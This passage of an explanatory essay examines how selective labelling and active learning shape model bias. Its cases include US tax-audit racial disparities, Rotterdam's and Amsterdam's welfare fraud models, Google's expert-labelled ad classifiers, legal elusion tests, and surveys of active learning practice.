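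Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used the random audits to investigate a large racial disparity. Measuring the disparity required only a list of whom the IRS had audited and an estimate of each person's race, not random audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million returns from 2014. They found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

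The range comes from using the race estimates in two ways. One splits each audit between the groups according to the estimated probabilities, so if someone has a 50% chance of being Black, half the audit counts towards each group. This mixes the groups together and understates the gap. The other fits a straight line relating audits to the estimated probabilities, and in this case overstates the gap. Elzayn and colleagues confirmed the direction of both errors with North Carolina voter records, which include race.

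Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Audit selection in this group was largely automated, and the IRS does not take race into account. To find out why the disparity arose anyway, the researchers needed to know what audits of other claimants would have found. Ordinary audits covered only people the IRS had already selected, so the researchers pooled 71,878 random audits from five years and tested different selection rules on them.

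The result depended on what the rule was designed to predict. A rule designed to find overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others. A rule designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax selected them less often, because the largest sums came from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The second rule would also find more unpaid tax, though each audit would cost more. So a large part of the disparity came from the choice of target label. Black claimants also overclaimed credits more often on average, but not by enough to account for the disparity, and Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the prediction model widened it.

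Random audits put honest taxpayers through needless examinations. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one system could both find unpaid tax and estimate the total amount owed. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and let each selection rule choose 600 returns a year, with results arriving a year late.

Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts people into groups by predicted unpaid tax. It picks a group at random, favoring those with higher average predictions, and then picks a person at random from that group. Because these selection probabilities are known, importance weights make the population estimate unbiased. The table shows two versions. "Average error" is how far the estimate, averaged over 20 runs, was from the truth, and "spread" is how much the estimate varied between runs.

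| Selection rule | Unpaid tax found | Average error | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits alone | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling (1) | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
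| Adaptive Bin Sampling (2) | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Choosing 60 of the 600 audits at random reduced revenue by about 5% but cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%. That looks worthwhile for any agency that now audits only the cases with the highest scores.

The case for Adaptive Bin Sampling is less clear. Its estimates are right on average, but a government runs it only once. Combining average error and spread in the standard way (adding their squares and taking the square root) gives a typical error of about 10% for the third rule in the table and 25% to 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still prefer their method because unbiased estimates are a priority in tax policy and nothing guarantees that the error in a model's estimate will stay small.

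They also tried a rule that gave extra weight to people whose predictions were uncertain, as active learning often does. It led to audits of people with higher incomes than the rule that selected only the highest predictions, but uncovered no more unpaid tax. This may be because unpaid tax varies so much among the rich that predictions remain uncertain however many labels the model has.

### Rotterdam's mixed records

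From 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the benefit rules. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data and found that officials investigated the 1,000 or so highest-ranked people each year. The city built a new model every year from the latest investigations, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*.

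Rotterdam also carried out random checks, but it mixed the results with those from its other investigations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the training data covered 12,707 people. Investigators had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips and some in campaigns such as a check on all the men in one postcode area. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample.

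A mixture like this can make two groups look different when they aren't. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. Investigators check 1,000 men at random and find 200 violations. They check 1,000 women after tips, which are right half the time, and find 500. Every label is correct, but a model trained on these records will predict that women are two and a half times as likely as men to break the rules. Nobody outside Rotterdam's government knows whether this happened there, because the city would not disclose how it had selected each person. Training the model on the random cases alone, or at least testing it on them, would have avoided the problem.

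The data also contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores. (According to the register entry, the algorithm did not process age, but the files that Lighthouse Reports examined contradict this.) The model probably scored younger people higher because it had too few examples of them to learn from. A runaway loop like the one in the urn model seems unlikely, because it would have filled the data with young people.

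Lighthouse Reports found that the model was about twice as likely to flag people who struggled with Dutch as people who spoke it well. It also flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. The journalists did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they could not test whether the model was wrong more often about these groups. The city stopped using the model around the end of 2021 and later gave up on an improved version after concluding that it could not rule out bias.

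### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam had these failures in mind when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The city left nationality, gender and age out of the model, consulted outside experts and tested for bias before using it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the training data came from 3,400 past investigations.

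Those investigations were not a fair sample of applicants. More than half carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The labels were also doubtful, because the city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains.

In an early test, the model scored past applications and staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depend heavily on the measure.

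| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. That measure is also practical where labels are selective, because it needs outcomes only for the people who were flagged. The third measure requires someone to find out how many of the unflagged applicants deserved investigation.

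To close the gap, the city reweighted its training data. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the rest, it did the opposite. In the next test, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in wrong flags between parents and people without children had grown.

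The city then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Before the pilot, the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, had described the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at judging applications. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000.

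Nobody has explained the reversal. A cut-off that was too low could explain the extra investigations, because the model had learned from data in which most people were worth investigating, but it could not explain the change in who was wrongly flagged. Chance could explain some of the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the gap would be only 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily arise by chance.

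Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' bias before the pilot. They too had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. So when Amsterdam abandoned the model, it went back to a process with the same kind of bias it had found in the pilot.

It is harder to say whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer during the pilot, because accounts of it differ. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left the pilot with no control group for comparison.

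Without a controlled comparison, a city's records can show whom it investigated, what investigators found, and how often it investigated people in each group who had done nothing wrong. That evidence can be enough to stop a project, as it was in Amsterdam. But the records can't show how many violations the city missed among people it didn't investigate, or whether another selection method would have worked better. Wrong flags might also rise after a model is introduced because the applicants or investigators changed. To separate these causes from the model's effect, a city could randomly assign applications to the model or to a caseworker. It could also investigate a small random sample of unflagged applications to estimate how many violations were missed.

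### A few hundred expert labels at Google

A lack of separate comparisons also makes it hard to interpret a result from Google, which used active learning to train models that detect unsafe advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the work, which Google published in August 2025. The new approach replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 labels from experts, collected over five or six rounds and directed at examples near the model's decision boundary. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with experts was 55% to 65% higher than under the usual approach.

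In that comparison, the number of labels fell by a factor of about 220 to 400. The 10,000 in the title is the largest reduction in Google's production systems.

The Google result is good evidence that combining active learning with expert labellers works for this task, but weak evidence about what active learning contributed, because Google changed the choice of examples and the choice of labellers at the same time. A few hundred expert labels on random advertisements might have produced much of the improvement, particularly since the test measured agreement with experts. Separating the two effects would require two more conditions, one with experts labelling random advertisements and one with crowd workers labelling those near the decision boundary. The music experiment described earlier varied the two separately, and both helped.

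### Checking what the lawyers threw away

Lawyers have used active learning in practice for longer. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. In 2012, a federal court approved the use of predictive models for this search in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In a common version, lawyers label some documents, a model ranks the rest, and the lawyers read the documents it ranks highest. Their decisions are added to the training data, and the process repeats until the lawyers find almost no relevant documents. The query rule therefore favours documents likely to be relevant over uncertain ones, as in Rotterdam.

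That stopping point could be misleading, because a model that has missed a whole kind of document will also stop finding relevant ones. Lawyers therefore run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents they are about to discard.

Suppose the review has found 40,000 relevant documents and is about to discard 400,000 others. The lawyers read 1,500 of those 400,000 and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant. This suggests that about 4,000 relevant documents are among them, so the review has found 40,000 out of about 44,000, or 91%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 86% and 95%.

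A welfare office or tax authority could likewise check a random sample of the people its model considers safe. The random audits in the United States are in effect a large elusion test. The main difference from sampling discarded emails is that these checks burden the people selected.

The test is much better at estimating the total number of relevant documents missed than at finding a small group of them. If 400 of the discarded documents concerned one secret payment and used a code word the model had never seen in a relevant document, a sample of 1,500 would include one or two of them on average, and would have about a 22% chance of including none. The lawyers would have to read about 3,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would also have to recognise it as relevant, which they may not do if they share the original reviewers' misunderstanding of what counts.

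## Surveys of practitioners and of the literature

The cases above don't show how common active learning is, or why teams that could use it choose not to. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?*, put such questions to people who work on language technology and received 144 complete responses. (The final version appeared in March 2026 as *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*.)

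### Who answered, and how many use active learning

The researchers kept the survey open for six weeks from mid-December 2024. They advertised it on mailing lists and social media, asked the makers of labelling tools to pass it on, and emailed 601 people who had co-written papers on active learning, though 139 of the addresses no longer worked. Of the 1,124 people who opened the survey, 171 started answering and 144 finished. About three quarters worked in academia, and 42 lived in Germany.

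The emails substantially raised the share of respondents who had used active learning. Of the 120 respondents who had used a computational method to cope with a shortage of labels, 63 (53%) had used active learning. But 33 of all 144 respondents came through the emails, and 27 of those had used it. Without them, the figure is 36 out of 89, or 40%, level with the least used of the eight methods on the list. Even 40% may be too high for the field, because the survey had active learning in its title and people who care about the method had more reason to answer. A similar survey in 2009 found 20%, but Romberg and colleagues don't treat the difference as a trend, since neither sample represents the field.

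Later papers cite the same survey for opposite claims. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* cites it as evidence that active learning "remains widely used". *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that practitioners rarely use the method, and Gonsior helped run the survey it cites. The results better support the first claim if one considers only the respondents, but the second if one accounts for who responded.

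### Is labelling still a bottleneck?

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* also reports that 94% of practitioners consider labelling a limiting factor. This figure covers only the 138 respondents who had already run into a shortage of labelled data, 130 of whom agreed. The other six respondents were not asked, but if all six had disagreed, the share would still be 90%.

The wording is a bigger problem. Respondents agreed that labelled data limits *supervised* learning, but supervised learning means training on labelled examples, so it would be odd to disagree. A more revealing question was whether generative AI could already, or would soon, produce the training data for tasks they used to solve with supervised learning. About 30% agreed and 43% disagreed.

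Romberg and colleagues raised the possibility that language models had made active learning obsolete only when asking respondents who had ruled out the method for future projects to choose a reason. Three people reached that question, and all three chose a different answer, that the method does not work well enough in practice.

Respondents' plans are better evidence that they had not given up on the method. Of the 48 who had used active learning with human labellers, 42 would use it again. Of the 56 who had never used it, 30 would consider it, 21 said they didn't know enough to answer, and only one ruled it out. However, they answered before GPT-5.2 cheaply labelled the whole pool of TikTok comments. Romberg and colleagues also asked for predictions, and the most common, from eight of the 26 people who replied, was that language models would do some or all of the labelling.

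### Why others don't use it

The survey offered a list of reasons to 57 people who had used other methods but not active learning. They could choose more than one.

| Reason for not using active learning | People, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Not enough expertise | 28 |
| Too much work to set up | 21 |
| Knew of no suitable tool | 18 |
| Had never heard of it | 14 |
| Not convinced it would cut costs | 14 |
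| Could not estimate the savings in advance | 12 |
| Wanted to avoid sampling bias | 10 |
| Did not fit the project | 5 |

(The main text of the paper prints the counts of 14 and 12 for the two reasons about cost as if they were percentages. They should be 25% and 21%. The appendix repeats the mistake and concludes that doubts were more common among people who had not come through the emails, but the correct figures for the two samples are almost the same.)

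Most of these reasons concern effort and knowledge, but ten people avoided active learning because they expected it to bias their data, a concern that the theory described earlier partly supports. Six of the 36 users who rated the method as less than very effective also said that it had created a sampling bias. Hardly anyone seems to use active learning to reduce bias. Saving on labels was a motive for 55 of the 63 users. The list of motives did not include fairness, but only five people added a motive of their own.

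Of the 48 respondents who had used active learning with human labellers, 31 called it effective or very effective. That is encouraging, but it is hard to know what they were comparing it with. A team that spends its labelling budget once, on active learning, doesn't find out how well a random sample would have done, and Romberg and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had checked. Teams most often stopped because they ran out of money or time (18 of 48), rather than because of results on separate test data (15).

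### Why published gains are hard to reproduce

Published results conflict on whether active learning saves money. Gonsior and colleagues set out to explain the contradictions by running the largest experiment on active learning so far. They combined 92 data sets, 28 implementations of query rules, six batch sizes, three kinds of model, five ways of splitting the data into training and test sets, and 20 starting sets for each split, for a total of 4,636,800 combinations. The largest earlier comparison had 140,625. The runs took about 3.6 million hours of processor time, or roughly 400 years on a single processor core.

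After ranking the query rules on the full results, they ranked the rules again on random subsets of the runs. With fewer than about 2,000 runs, the new ranking could be almost anything. With about 4,000 or more, its correlation with the full ranking was nearly always between 0.8 and 1. Two careful but small studies can therefore disagree about which rule is best.

Seven of the 17 earlier comparisons that Gonsior and colleagues list had fewer than 4,000 runs. One of those seven had only 140 runs, because it tested seven rules on four data sets with five starting sets each.

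More runs are not enough if they all use the same settings. When the researchers fixed the batch size at 20, or used only one kind of model, the correlation with the full ranking never reached 0.95. Yet 13 of the 17 earlier comparisons used a single batch size. The researchers recommend listing a wide range of settings and drawing a few thousand combinations at random, which takes little computation compared with the experiment itself.

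The choice of software also affected results, sometimes more than the choice of rule, for several rules that came from more than one programming package. The results of two versions of a rule called QUIRE had a correlation of only 0.45. Chance explains some of this, since even two versions of random sampling had a correlation of 0.79, but it can hardly explain all of it. If a paper names only the rule, such as entropy sampling, other researchers may not have enough information to repeat the experiment.

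The average gains were small. Only margin sampling, which picks examples whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities, ranked above random sampling overall. On most data sets the rules differed by less than 1%, and no rule did well on all of them. The ranking slightly penalizes slow or unreliable software, because a run that crashed or took more than five minutes per round counted as zero. But fewer than 2% of the runs were missing, mostly from QUIRE and the largest data sets.

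The choice of starting set made little difference to the ranking in the large experiment, where every starting set contained an example of each class. The experiment measured each rule's average performance, which can stay the same even when the rule does badly on a small group. The result is therefore consistent with the hate speech experiment, in which a skewed starting set left out whole religions.

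The experiment treated every label as correct and did not measure group disparities. Findings about fairness are probably harder to reproduce, because most of them rest on small groups and a few familiar data sets.

### What people do in research on bias

Romberg and colleagues asked about reducing the amount of labeling. The broadest recent source on people's role in reducing bias is Hashky and Ragan's (2026) review of 100 papers, *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*. It covers bias in AI generally, and active learning is a small part of it.

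The two researchers searched for papers on bias from 2018 to 2024 at seven conferences, three on machine learning and four that they class as human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They left words such as "human" out of the search because authors often don't say who has to carry out their method. The search returned 833 records. The researchers removed duplicates, abstracts and reviews, which left 672, and then read titles and abstracts to narrow these to 175. They then dropped 75 papers that did not propose a way to reduce bias.

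For each of the remaining 100 papers, they identified who would have to do something for the proposal to work. One paper could involve several kinds of people.

| Who has to act | Papers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning practitioners | 97 |
| Policymakers | 16 |
| Labellers | 9 |
| Experts in the subject | 5 |
| People who use the system | 4 |

The 97 is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 100 proposals were algorithms, and any new algorithm needs someone to install it. Many of these need a person only for that setup. The smaller numbers are rough, since Hashky and Ragan often had to infer the roles from the text. The one active learning example they discuss at length resembles the guided search described earlier. People used a text search to find the examples the model needed, which made it learn faster and at a lower cost.

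Hashky and Ragan also sorted the papers by aim. Some aimed to make models fair to different groups, while others aimed to make them robust, meaning that they keep working on unfamiliar data. Machine-learning conferences accounted for 73% of the robustness papers, and human-computer interaction accounted for 60% of the fairness papers. Hashky and Ragan conclude that machine-learning researchers tend to put performance first, while human-computer interaction researchers put more weight on social and ethical bias.

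The difference is real but smaller than this suggests. Each field supplied 50 papers, so the percentages imply about 70 fairness papers and 30 robustness papers in all. Machine-learning conferences would then have published about 28 on fairness and 22 on robustness, so fairness was the more common aim there too. The split for human-computer interaction would be about 42 to 8. Much of that imbalance comes from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that supplied 32 of the field's 50 papers. Most of the proposals in the FAccT papers were algorithms.

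The fields differ more clearly in their methods. The machine-learning papers relied on experiments with existing data. The Adult income data and the COMPAS arrest records were the two most common datasets in the review. The human-computer interaction papers also used interviews, case studies and experiments with users. Only two of the 100 papers tested a proposal in the setting where people would use it.

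The review included only papers that proposed a remedy, so it can't show how often remedies fail. It would miss a result like Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model. A team that tries a remedy, finds that it doesn't help and moves on has little reason to write a conference paper, and a company may have good reasons not to.

### Who decides what to collect, and whether labellers have a say

Five of the 100 papers used surveys, interviews or focus groups to develop their proposals, and all five produced principles or guidelines. The review therefore provides more evidence about how researchers think teams should choose their data than about how teams actually choose it.

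The most detailed example is a project on feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. As Hashky and Ragan describe it, activists helped design both the data set and the models. When a model did badly on some cases, the team could look for more of them, but it could also ask whom its definition of feminicide left out. People have to ask that second question, because a query rule only selects cases within the existing categories.

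Labellers rarely have that much influence, though in one medical imaging project they helped design the labelling process. Most of the other examples in the review are ways of managing labellers, such as recruiting from more countries, combining the answers of people with different politics, or reminding workers that their own views might affect their judgement. These may well reduce label bias, but labellers still don't decide the categories or instructions. Another paper recommends better working conditions for labellers.

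Romberg and colleagues asked the 48 survey respondents who had used active learning with human labellers about their latest project. Subject experts did some of the labelling in 29 projects, project team members in 20, and non-experts in 12. The survey probably reached few people who label for a living, so these are the accounts of those who ran the projects.

Disagreement between labellers was mostly missing from the data. In 15 projects, each example had at most one label, so no disagreement could appear. Another 14 settled disputed examples by assigning one of two labels, and six deleted them. This matters more in active learning than elsewhere because uncertainty sampling, the most common selection rule in these projects, tends to pick the examples people disagree about. Hard, ambiguous or subjective cases were the most commonly named obstacle, cited by 37 of all 63 users.

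In 21 of the 48 projects, difficult examples led the team to revise its labelling scheme, for instance by adding a category. Twelve of these teams relabelled their earlier examples, but six did not, so they trained their models on labels from two versions of the scheme. Romberg and colleagues did not ask who had suggested the changes. Labellers who belong to the team can propose a new category themselves, whereas crowd workers who see the same problem may have nobody to report it to.
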